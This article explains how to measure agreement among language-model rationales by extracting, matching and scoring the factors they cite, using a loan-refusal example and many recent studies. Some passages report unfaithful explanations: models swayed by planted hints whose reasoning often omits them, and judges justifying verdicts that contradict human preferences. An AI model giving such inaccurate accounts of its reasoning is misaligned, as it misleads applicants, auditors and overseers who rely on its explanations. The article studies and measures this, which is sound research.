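# Measuring agreement among language-model rationales by the factors they cite

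## Decisions, rationales and the factors they cite

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make or recommend many decisions, such as whether to refuse a loan, which of two answers is better, or whether a message needs a person's attention. When asked for its reasons, a model writes a few sentences of explanation, called a rationale. The same model asked again, or a different model, can make the same decision but give different reasons. Measuring agreement by cited factors quantifies this difference by listing the considerations each rationale names and counting how many the lists have in common.

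A factor is a consideration that can bear on a decision, such as missed payments in a loan application. A cited factor is one that a rationale names as bearing on the decision, whether or not it influenced the model. If the rationale names missed payments, they are a cited factor even if the model would have refused the loan without them. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the cited factors are the ones that influenced the decision. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. They argue that language models' explanations of their own decisions are highly plausible but questionably faithful.

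The word "rationale" has meant several things. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey of explanation methods in natural language processing, dates the idea in that field to 2007. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) distinguishes highlights, which are parts of the input marked as important, from free-text explanations, and records an objection that "rationale" suggests human-like intent. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, still use the word for a set of input features, which is closer to a list of cited factors. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, use it for a free-text justification. Work with language models usually starts from this kind of rationale, so the cited factors have to be extracted from the text.

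### One refusal, two rationales

Suppose a lender puts one application to a language model twice, and both runs end in refusal. The first run produces rationale A:

> The applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 48%, which leaves little room for another repayment. The applicant also has three missed payments on the credit file and started the current job only four months ago.

The second run produces rationale B:

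> The main worry is a history of late payments on existing credit. Monthly obligations already take nearly half of income, and the sum requested is large for someone in that position. Steady earnings count in the applicant's favour but do not outweigh these concerns.

In list form, with the direction of each factor in brackets:

| Position | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt-to-income ratio (against) | missed payments (against) |
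| 2 | missed payments (against) | debt-to-income ratio (against) |
| 3 | short time in current job (against) | loan size (against) |
| 4 | none | steady income (in favour) |

A human reader quickly sees that the same two reasons appear in the rationales, in swapped order. A program that searches for identical phrases finds no matches, because the wording of each factor differs between rationales.

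Some refusals mention factors in the applicant's favour. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a refusal that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a case in a German credit dataset. The length of the requested loan was the strongest factor against the applicant, and the credit history counted in favour. A separate program had made the prediction, and Claude was given a numerical breakdown of it to put into words, so the researchers could check the prose against the numbers. There is usually no such breakdown when a model explains its own decision.

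### Why the reasons change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical, and they mostly are. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the remaining differences to hardware effects, such as many calculations running at once on a graphics processor, and notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these effects barely change the probabilities of tokens near 0 or 1 but matter much more between 0.2 and 0.8. The tokens that begin a list of reasons plausibly fall in that middle range, because a weak application has several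 faults and any of them could be listed first.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often repeated runs produce different text. With the same prompt and a temperature of zero, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs and about 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's produced distinct outputs. Altering the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Both models are small and now old. The figures also count an output as new if a single word differs, so they show how easily the wording changes but not how often the cited factors change.

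Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which changing a prompt's spacing or capitalization, or leaving out a single comma, altered a model's answer. They add that asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. Anyone comparing rationales should therefore first check that the decisions match. If a third run approves the loan, its rationale explains a different decision, so low overlap with rationale A is unsurprising.

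Another source of variation is that different models can interpret the same question differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score the question-and-answer part of 1,946 company earnings calls on measures such as sentiment and political risk, and justify each score in writing. In a Best Buy call from November 2024, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the political risk at 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen scored it at 0.00, though its justification also mentioned the tariffs. The models disagreed about whether a tariff is a political risk, but a list of factors alone would record this as agreement, which is one reason to record direction as well.

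### Three comparisons, four steps

The simplest comparison is between repeated runs of one model on one case. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, did this with language models that grade other models' output. These judges checked whether texts for human-resources departments followed their instructions, such as a 200-word limit. Their verdicts agreed in more than 99% of runs. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala took the key item from each (for a word limit, the word count that the judge reported), grouped equivalent items, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. On counting tasks, that share fell to about 19%. However, the grouping separated even 155 words from 156, so some of the instability comes from miscounting rather than a change in reasons.

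A second comparison is between different models on the same case. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to match clients with financial advisors and to name the three client features that most influenced each choice. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The third comparison is with a reference, such as a human expert's reasons or the lender's own written criteria. A reference has a special standing that a second run lacks, so it makes sense to ask how many of its factors the model found. Run-to-run figures help in interpreting the result. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from court judgments, and a tax-law expert compared two of its runs. The runs matched at 78.3% on F1, a score that combines how much of each list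 the other covers. The same model matched human annotators at 72.7% to 83.6%. The two runs differed from each other about as much as the model differed from the annotators, so the gap between model and human should not be attributed entirely to a difference in legal judgment.

All three comparisons use the same procedure:

1. Extract the cited factors from each rationale, as in the table above.
2. Match the entries, by deciding for instance that "a debt-to-income ratio of 48%" and "monthly obligations already take nearly half of income" are the same factor.
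3. Score the overlap. Rationales A and B name five different factors between them and share two.
4. Compare the score with a baseline, meaning the overlap to expect from lists that have no particular connection.

Methods that compare whole texts skip the first two steps. Word overlap counts the words that two rationales share. Embedding similarity uses a trained model to turn each rationale into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measures how close the two lists are. Either method can rate A and B as similar simply because they discuss the same loan in similar language, and neither identifies the factors on which they differ.

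The chance baseline is the easiest step to leave out, and it can change the conclusion. Pawar and colleagues ran a second task in which the same models rated how risky a prompt was and named three risk categories. The average overlap was higher than in the advisor task, at 0.729, but only three or four categories applied to any one prompt, while the advisor task offered 18 client features. Two random picks of three share a sixth of their entries on average when drawn from 18 options, and three-quarters when drawn from four. So the advisor task's 0.676 is far above chance, while the 0.729 may be no better than random choice among the risks that were present.

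In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that readers and models pick out of web documents. In the median document, each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers shared about four of their picks, and two models shared nearly nine. Much of this overlap came from where the sentences stood on the page, so their score subtracts the overlap that remains when a program redraws each set from sentences of similar length and position.

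### Feature attribution

Several of the statistics for comparing factor lists come from older work on conventional prediction programs, such as credit-scoring models. A feature is an input to such a program, for example the applicant's income. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe an attribution method as one that gives every feature a number for its importance to a particular decision. Two such methods, LIME and SHAP, are widely used. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the program's behaviour around one case and reports the coefficients. SHAP divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. For the refused loan, an attribution might give the debt-to-income ratio 0.31 towards refusal, missed payments 0.22 towards refusal, steady income 0.09 towards approval, and the applicant's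 postcode almost nothing.

Sorting the features in an attribution by size and keeping the top k gives a list much like a list of cited factors. Shanklin and colleagues describe this top-k rule as the most common way of getting a short list from an attribution. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines a set of statistics on such lists, following interviews with data scientists about what counts as disagreement between explanations. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The statistics can also be used on rationales because they need only a list and, in some cases, an order or a direction.

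However, the lists are produced differently. An attribution method calculates a score for every feature from the prediction program, by altering inputs or tracing how the output responds. A rationale is more text from the model. It lists only three or four factors, with no reason given for stopping there, and it can include factors that match no input field, such as "general financial instability". High feature agreement between two attributions is therefore a different kind of evidence from high overlap between two rationales, even when the formula is the same.

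### What the score is for

One use is auditing the explanations that institutions give to the people they make decisions about. In the United States, as Shanklin and colleagues explain, a creditor that refuses a loan must send a notice listing the "principal reasons", which must reflect the real basis of the decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) adds that a fluent but ungrounded account is dangerous because it can be more persuasive than the correct one. A sensible applicant who received rationale A would stay in the new job for a year and reapply, but would ask for a smaller loan after receiving rationale B. If both rationales came from runs on the same application, the advice would depend on chance, and a low overlap score would reveal that. A low score would not show which rationale was accurate, and even a perfect score would not show that either was, because a model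 can repeat the same wrong reason every time.

Comparing factors can also check whether models that agree on an answer agree on the reasons, which matters because people tend to take agreement among several models as reassurance. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found pairs of models that agreed on 81% of medical exam answers while sharing under 9% of the concepts they cited. Boustanifar and Mansouri report a milder version. They found that their seven models ranked the earnings calls very similarly on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85, but the embedding similarity of the justifications averaged 0.69, which they call moderate. Without a baseline, 0.69 is hard to interpret. It also doesn't distinguish models that relied on different passages from models that only phrased things differently. A comparison of factors is meant to separate those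 cases.

The score also helps to grade automated judges, which can reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *PRIMEAPE* collected about 11,000 human preferences with written rationales, in seven languages, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write rationales that fit their own verdicts even when those verdicts contradict the human preference. A rationale that fits its verdict is therefore little evidence that the judge reasoned well, and its reasons need to be compared with someone else's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) matches a judge's reasons one to one with human reasons. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini preferred the same answer, but o3 checked facts and matched 75% of the human reasons, while o3-mini relied on formatting and emojis and matched none.

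*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a large scale in medicine, where language-model judges and clinicians assessed whether a chatbot's answer to a patient left out anything important. It compares 8,725 pairs of explanations in which both the judge and the clinician had called the answer incomplete. In 24.6% of pairs the judge had identified the clinician's main concern, in 45.2% the concerns partly overlapped, and in 30.2% they were entirely different. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. Another language model sorted the pairs after being shown some examples that two of the authors had labelled, so the exact percentages depend on what that model counted as a match.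 The sorting was also lenient in that a judge was not penalized for raising extra concerns as long as it included the clinician's.

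## Extracting the list of factors from a rationale

A researcher can ask the model to list the factors along with its decision, or let it explain the decision in ordinary prose and extract the factors afterwards. Asking for a list avoids extraction errors but changes what the model writes. Extracting the factors afterwards doesn't alter the rationale, but every factor the extractor misses or invents changes the overlap score.

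### Asking the model for a list

The request can be as simple as "give your decision and list the factors behind it". The model can answer in its own words or choose from a fixed list of permitted names, called a factor catalogue. Pawar and colleagues used something close to a catalogue, asking models to pick three of 18 client features. Legal researchers have used catalogues for much longer. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes CATO, a classic system for trade-secret disputes. CATO's catalogue contains 26 factors that legal experts distilled from case narratives, each marked with the party it favours.

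Asking the model for a list of factors leaves no prose to interpret, and having it choose from a catalogue also removes most of the work of matching differently worded factors. However, the request affects which factors it names. A model that must name three factors will name three, even if its prose would have given one reason or five. Had the lender asked for exactly three, the second run would probably have dropped steady income, the one factor in the applicant's favour. A catalogue may also prompt a model to select a factor it would not otherwise have cited, such as the applicant's employment history.

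A list can also influence the decision if the model writes it first, whereas one written afterward can only justify the decision. For these reasons, the factors in a requested list may differ from those the model would have given the applicant, so a lender that sends applicants prose explanations should audit those explanations. Measuring the difference requires running the same cases once with a requested list and once with prose.

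Comparisons are harder to interpret when the two sides were given different instructions. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, people and language models chose the better of two replies and explained why. The people wrote freely and never saw the benchmark's scoring rubric, whereas the models structured their rationales around its five dimensions. *HEART* then mapped both sets of rationales to a shared codebook and adjusted for length, position and verbosity. These steps can't undo the effect of the rubric, which gives a model reason to comment on all five dimensions, while a person will usually mention whatever stood out.

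### Extracting the factors afterwards

Extraction from prose works on existing rationales, including ones written by people, and it keeps the model's selection of reasons. The extractor can be a person, a conventional program or another language model. People are slow and expensive. Programs that search for fixed phrases cost almost nothing, but they miss reworded factors, such as the debt-to-income ratio in rationale B.

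Language models handle rewording better. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compared several extractors with expert labels on whether a text had features such as an emotional appeal or an implicit threat. GPT-5-chat reached an F1 of 0.80, GPT-4o 0.79, two smaller Qwen3 models 0.76 and 0.71, and a classifier based on embeddings 0.56. Letting a model reason at length before answering lowered its score by two to four points, probably because the reasoning led it to find features in borderline texts that the experts had judged more directly. Better models are now available and would probably score higher, but a reasoning model isn't necessarily a better extractor.

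One way to catch invented factors is to require a quotation for each one. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) has the extracting model attach a passage from the source to every factor, and the software discards factors without one. The model also records each factor's expected direction. From a remark about the economy, for instance, it extracted increased job hunting as a medium-term influence that would push an index down. The quotation requirement does not catch missed factors, and a real quotation can still come from a sentence that gives no reason.

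Another approach fixes the list of possible factors before reading the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) has a language model list the concepts in a question, such as the ages, genders and skills of two applicants for a nursing job. The model then judges whether each explanation implies that a given concept influenced the answer. The paper also applies this method to medical questions, where the concepts are pieces of clinical evidence. Repeating the process over many runs shows how often explanations cite each concept. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations cited traits or skills 85% of the time, age 62% of the time and gender never. A series of yes-or-no questions is easier to check than an open-ended list, but this method can't capture a reason with no counterpart in the question, such as "general financial instability".

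### Deciding what counts as cited

Whoever does the extraction needs rules for borderline cases. The last sentence of rationale B contains several such cases: "Steady earnings count in the applicant's favour but do not outweigh these concerns."

Steady income counts against the decision, which was a refusal. An extractor prompted to list the reasons for refusal would leave it out, while one prompted to list the considerations would include it. It belongs in the list, with its direction recorded, because the sentence presents it as relevant to the decision. CATO likewise includes factors for both sides of a dispute.

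A dismissed factor is different from an outweighed one because it is mentioned only to deny that it matters. Steady earnings would have been a dismissed factor if rationale B had included a statement that they were irrelevant for a loan of this size. It is sensible to leave dismissed factors off the list or store them separately.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much can depend on a rule of this kind. The data are 10,276 cases in which a model switched to a wrong answer after researchers had planted a hint pointing to it. Three classifiers then judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint as a factor:

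- A set of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases that the patterns had missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap was largest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the second method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. In a typical case, the model wrote that a professor had suggested B, then did its own analysis and reported that it also arrived at B. The patterns counted the mention, but Claude did not because the analysis appeared to be independent of the suggestion. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion paper, reports that the three voting models also had instructions to look for a hint that was "load-bearing", but they never saw the cases that the patterns had already accepted. The choice of method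 also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve by the second method and seventh by Claude's judgments. No person labelled these cases, so the comparison can't show which classifier was right, and Young considers both readings defensible.

Implied factors cause the opposite problem, because a strict extractor misses them and a generous one extracts too many. Young gives the example of a model that chose the answer "most consistent with the expected format". Claude counted this as a reference to a hint hidden in the question's metadata, but the patterns did not match it. In rationale B, "nearly half of income" plainly expresses the debt-to-income ratio without using the term. Inferring from "steady earnings" that the applicant has been in the same job for years is more of a stretch. A workable rule is to accept a factor if the extractor can point to words that express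 it, and to reject it if the inference requires a further assumption.

Rationales also restate facts without using them as reasons. Rationale B mentions "existing credit", but only to say where the late payments occurred, so having other credit is not a separate factor. Language models seem to find this distinction hard. In *From Judgments to Issues*, two tax-law experts listed only the legal references that the judge had used to settle an issue. Their lists matched each other with an F1 score of 97.1%, while the model's lists matched theirs at about 74%. A filter had already removed nearly all the references that the model made up, and most of the remaining references that the experts rejected appeared in the judgment but weren't relevant to the issue.

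Finally, a phrase can contain more than one factor. "Steady earnings" could refer to the amount the applicant earns, to the stability of the job, or to both. If the extractor lists job stability separately, a later step may match it with the short time in the current job from rationale A, although the two point in opposite directions. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of factors in both lists by the number in either, changes with each reading:

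| Reading of "steady earnings" | Factors in B | Shared with A | In either list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, because it does not support refusal | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| One factor: steady income | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Two factors: income and job stability | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

All three readings are reasonable, so the rule has to be set before anyone looks at the scores. The calculations for A and B use the second reading.

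An extractor should also be free to assign several factors to one passage. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) describes a program that put each failed mathematics solution in a single category by testing for one category after another and stopping at the first match. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, so the share placed in one particular category ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order of the tests.

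### How missed factors lower the score

Suppose two rationales cite exactly the same factors, so the true Jaccard index is 1. An extractor processes each rationale separately and finds any given factor with probability r, its recall. If the misses are independent, there are three possibilities for each factor:

- Both lists contain it, with probability r².
- Exactly one list contains it, with probability 2r(1 − r).
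- Neither list contains it, with probability (1 − r)².

Factors missing from both lists drop out of the calculation, because the Jaccard index only counts factors that appear somewhere. The expected index is therefore the probability of appearing in both lists divided by the probability of appearing in at least one:

r² / (r² + 2r(1 − r)) = r / (2 − r)

This gives 0.92 for a recall of 0.96, 0.82 for 0.9 and 0.67 for 0.8. An extractor that finds four out of five factors therefore makes two rationales that cite identical factors appear to disagree on a third of them. The formula holds on average for lists of any length, but the score for a single pair can be far from the average when the lists have only three or four factors.

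The loss is proportionally smaller but still noticeable when the rationales really differ. For A and B, whose true index is 0.40, a recall of 0.9 lowers the expected index to about 0.35, and a recall of 0.8 to about 0.30.

The tax-court data allow a rough test of the formula. The model in *From Judgments to Issues* extracted 78 legal issues from 50 judgments in one run and 83 in another. The runs shared 63 issues, for a Jaccard index of 0.64. Both runs used identical texts, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, so all of the difference came from the extraction. The first run found 75.5% of the issues that either expert had listed and 84.1% of those on which the experts agreed. From these recall values, the formula predicts Jaccard indices of 0.61 and 0.73, and the observed 0.64 lies between them. This is consistent with the two runs missing issues largely independently, although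 the runs also included a few issues that no expert had listed, which the formula ignores.

Recall in that study was low partly because the researchers deliberately traded it for precision, telling the model in the prompt that a judgment typically has one or two main issues. The experts rejected only four of the model's 78 issues, but on the 20 judgments that both experts had read, the model found just 60% of one expert's issues and 76% of the other's. A prompt that asks for "the main reasons" behind a loan decision is likely to have the same effect.

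### Errors that raise the score

Independent errors lower the score, but shared errors can raise it. Suppose the extractor adds "overall creditworthiness" to every list because that factor is typical of loan decisions. Rationales A and B now appear to share three factors out of six, and their index rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Two lists of three factors with nothing in common would go from 0 to 0.14. Because the same extractor reads every rationale, such errors affect the whole dataset and look like agreement between the models.

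When the extractor misses the same factors in every rationale, the effect on the index is harder to predict. If it always overlooks factors in the applicant's favour, it misses steady income and the index for A and B rises to 0.50. If it always overlooks missed payments, which both rationales cite, the index falls to 0.25. If two rationales cite identical factors, the index stays at 1 as long as the extractor finds at least one of them. The formula r / (2 − r) describes independent misses, so an extractor that consistently misses the same factors will produce higher scores for such pairs without being more accurate.

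One extraction error can also lead to others. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), language models extracted information from research papers on natural-language generation, and the researchers checked 110 papers by hand. Almost all the errors were false positives, unlike the omissions in the tax-court study. Most of the errors on two later questions came from papers that the human annotators had excluded at the first question. When the models and the annotators agreed on the first question, agreement on the later ones rose to 92.5% and 96.2%. An extractor of loan factors could similarly add several false factors at once if it mistakes a summary of the application for the reasons behind the decision.

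### How reliable extractors are

The most useful evidence comes from Beesetty's study, which examines faults in reasoning rather than cited factors. The task is similar because a reader must decide whether a text contains something that could be expressed in many ways. Twelve models solved mathematics problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the solutions for "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. Native speakers of all eleven languages reviewed 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude Sonnet 5 about which final answers were correct, but on the 142 solutions they had marked wrong, they agreed with it about collapse only 50.7% of the time.

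Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters applied the label at random, each at their own usual rate. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The inspector saw collapse in 66% of the solutions and the reviewers saw it in 37%, so chance alone would produce 45.7% agreement. Kappa is then (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

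To test whether a kappa that low meant the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the same 142 solutions. On the 121 for which both reviewers gave a definite answer, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, while each agreed with the inspector at 0.094 or less. People could apply the category consistently, but the inspector was applying it differently.

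The prompt was the main cause of the low agreement. When the same model received the reviewers' instructions word for word, its kappa with the second reviewer rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions where both gave definite answers. The original prompt had a broader definition and told the model to look for evidence of several faults in every solution, which probably led it to find some. There were two other differences, and the experiment can't show which of the four mattered most. The reviewers had also all seen the same worked example, so some of their agreement may come from copying it. The result is still encouraging for factor extraction, because fixing a prompt is easier than fixing a model.

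Agreement between two extractors is weak evidence on its own. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the inspector at 0.333 but with the human reviewers at 0.090 or less. A comparison of only the two models would have shown moderate reliability and no sign that both were departing from human judgment.

In a second study, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extracted individual claims from the reasoning that models write while solving logic puzzles, such as a claim that a certain cell contains a 9. They repeated the extraction with six different language models and reported Jaccard indices from 0.65 to 0.98. Each index is the average overlap between three runs of a single extractor on the same text, so it measures how repeatable that extractor is, not how well the six extractors agree with one another. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because an extractor that made the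 same mistake in all three runs would still score perfectly.

Repeatability varied widely between models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS scored 0.65 on DeepSeek's reasoning, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 on the same material. The researchers counted two claims as the same only if the extracted records were identical, so the true overlap may be higher. But repeatability may be lower for reasons for refusing a loan, which lack the fixed form of claims about a puzzle grid.

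To compare the extractors, Berdoz and colleagues used a score for how focused the reasoning was, calculated from the claims and the logical links between them. They report that the score varied by only 1.9% across extractors. However, a version of the score that left out claims stating the solution ranged from 0.15 to 0.29 for Qwen3's reasoning, depending on the extractor. Even a stable score would not show that the extractors had found the same claims, because quite different sets of claims can produce the same score.

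### What a validation should report

A study that scores overlap should report its extractor's precision (the share of extracted factors that are correct) and recall, measured on a sample of the same rationales that it scores, because figures from other material don't carry over. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, measured a precision of 0.977 and a recall of 0.960 for points extracted from peer reviews, far better than the recall on tax judgments. Reviewers often number their points, which may make them easier to extract. The sample also has to cover the difficult cases. Beesetty first received reviews in only six of the eleven languages, which happened to be those in which the models performed best. In these reviews, the inspector and the reviewers reported collapse at nearly the same rate, 62% against 59%. The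 large gap appeared only when the reviews in the other five languages arrived.

At least two people should code the sample without seeing the extractor's output, using the same rules as the extractor. Their agreement with each other shows how well the task can be done. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for advice, checks whether its extractor disagrees with each of two annotators more than the annotators disagree with each other. This is a good test, but the study interprets its results generously. It counts the extractor as passing on the topics of 100 prompts, although the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.72 and the extractor agreed with each of them at 0.61.

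Precision and recall are most useful when broken down by factor. A stock factor that the extractor adds everywhere may barely affect the overall precision, but the breakdown will show its many false positives. Kappa becomes unstable at this level when nearly every rationale cites a factor or nearly none does. The two experts in *From Judgments to Issues* gave identical marks for the form of the model's summaries 79% of the time, yet their kappa was slightly negative because almost all the marks were fours and fives. Reporting the raw counts avoids this problem.

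Measuring agreement between extractors requires running a second extractor on each rationale, preferably a different model with a differently worded prompt, and comparing the two lists. Running the main extractor twice on each rationale is also useful. If two extractions of rationale A overlap at only 0.8, a score of 0.75 between A and another rationale is close to the highest score this extractor could have produced, even if the two rationales gave identical reasons.

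## Deciding when two factors are the same

Extraction turns the two loan refusals into two lists of phrases. Suppose rationale A yields "debt-to-income ratio", "missed payments" and "short time in current job", and rationale B yields "late payments", "monthly obligations nearly half of income", "large sum requested" and "steady income". Matching determines which of these seven phrases refer to the same factor. A human reader finds two matching pairs, which leaves five factors, two of them shared, and a Jaccard index of 0.40. A program's score can be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on how it matches the phrases.

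### Comparing the words

The strictest method counts two factors as the same only if their strings are identical. It makes very few false matches, but it finds no matches in the loan example, so the index is 0.

A slightly looser method first converts everything to lower case, strips the punctuation and reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "Missed payment" matches "missed payments". That still doesn't connect missed payments with late ones, so many programs also accept phrases that share enough of their words. "Missed payments" and "late payments" share one of three distinct words, for an overlap of 0.33. "Debt-to-income ratio" shares only "income" with "monthly obligations nearly half of income", for an overlap of 0.14 if the program ignores small words such as "to" and "of". But it also shares "income" with "steady income", and because that phrase is shorter, the overlap is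 0.25. Since this wrong match scores higher than the right one, no cut-off accepts both correct pairs and rejects the false one.

Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. It works well for catching misspellings but poorly for comparing meanings. Turning "missed payments" into "late payments" takes five changes. Dividing by the 15 characters in the longer phrase and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. Suppose a third rationale objected to what the money was for and the extractor called this "loan use". Its similarity to "loan size" is also 0.67 (1 − 3/9), although the two are different factors.

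A synonym list handles the first of these pairs correctly. Someone writes down in advance that "missed payments", "late payments" and "arrears" mean the same thing, and the program looks phrases up. Medicine has large published lists like this, but a lender would probably have to write its own. The list fails on any wording its author didn't foresee, and hardly anyone would think to include "monthly obligations nearly half of income". It also builds in some debatable decisions about which phrases are equivalent. A payment that arrived three days late is less serious than one that never arrived, so a lender might reasonably want to count "late payments" and "missed payments" as separate factors.

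Word-based methods work well on some material. *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well language models recall factual lists, uses word overlap to pair the entries of a model's list with the correct ones. A manual check of 3,313 pairings found 99.7% of them correct, and switching to embeddings changed the average score by less than 0.002. However, the entries are names, dates, numbers and titles, which are seldom reworded. Reasons for refusing a loan have no standard form, so this result is little evidence that word overlap would work for comparing rationales.

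Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of matching words, which differed in strictness, on the same rationales. DeepSeek-R1 classified texts and explained each choice. The comparison words came from a simple word-counting classifier and were the five with the most weight in its own prediction. Patil measured what share of the words supporting that prediction appeared in DeepSeek's explanation. For correctly classified encyclopedia entries, the share was 0.52 with normalized words, 0.52 with exact strings and 0.61 with edit distance. For film reviews, it was 0.23, 0.37 and 0.38, respectively.

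The exact-string figure for film reviews is higher than the normalized one, which is odd because normalizing should only add matches. Two identical words still have identical dictionary forms. Patil takes the higher figure as a sign that rationales copy words from the input, but copying wouldn't lower the normalized figure. A difference between the programs is a more likely cause. For example, the exact search may also have found words inside longer ones. Patil also describes the extra matches from edit distance as paraphrases. Some may be, but edit distance mostly finds variant spellings and endings, and it wouldn't link "arrears" to "missed payments".

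Under all three methods and on all four datasets, explanations of correct answers contained more of the supporting words than explanations of wrong answers did. The size of the difference varied with the method. For film reviews, it was 0.03 with normalized words and 0.12 with the other two methods. A poor matching method may therefore still show which of two groups of rationales has more overlap, even when it mismeasures the amount.

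### Comparing the meanings

Embeddings can match phrases that share no words. The program converts each phrase to an embedding and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, called their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It counts the phrases as the same factor if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

The rule for matching factors can greatly change an agreement score. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, had five models answer the same English questions in English and in Norwegian, and compared the keywords of the answers. The average Jaccard index was 0.017 when keywords had to be identical strings and 0.530 when they were matched using embeddings and a threshold of 0.70. The low figure is almost useless for comparing the content of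 the answers, because English and Norwegian words are rarely spelled the same.

The difference is also large within one language. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated both word overlap and cosine similarity between models' written justifications of earnings-call scores. Depending on what the models were scoring, the average word overlap ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 and the average cosine similarity from 0.41 to 0.73. The models may have agreed more than their wording suggests, but the gap between these figures doesn't establish that, because the two scales aren't comparable. A word overlap of 0.31 means that 31% of the words were shared, but cosine similarity isn't a percentage of shared content. Both measures also cover the whole justification, including the parts that give no reasons.

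The main weakness of embeddings is that they measure whether two phrases are related, not whether they mean the same thing. In the loan example, an embedding could easily match "short time in current job" with "steady income", since both are about employment. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, tested this with medical terminologies that list each concept's synonyms, so the right answer was known. They created pairs of lists, replaced terms with synonyms, and swapped some terms for different concepts. Embeddings did well when the different concepts were random, but considerably worse when the substitute was closely related to the original, broader than it, or spelled similarly. Most other methods were largely unaffected, and the researchers recommend against using embeddings for this purpose.

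Near misses like these are probably common in rationales, because two explanations of the same loan refusal will almost always cite related factors. One might cite missed payments and the other defaults or "credit history", and embeddings confuse pairs of this kind.

A language model can instead judge whether the two phrases mean the same thing. One way is to check whether each statement entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Wullschleger and colleagues estimate the probability of entailment in each direction, multiply the two and take the square root, so a pair scores highly only if both probabilities are high.

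On the loan example this test is too strict. "Three missed payments" implies "a history of late payments", but a history of late payments doesn't imply three missed ones. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.20, the score would be √(0.95 × 0.20), or about 0.44, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject a match that nearly every reader would accept. This happens because entailment compares claims, and two rationales can make different claims about the same factor. It is better to ask whether the phrases name the same consideration. That question is looser, though, and a model could match job tenure with steady income because both relate to employment.

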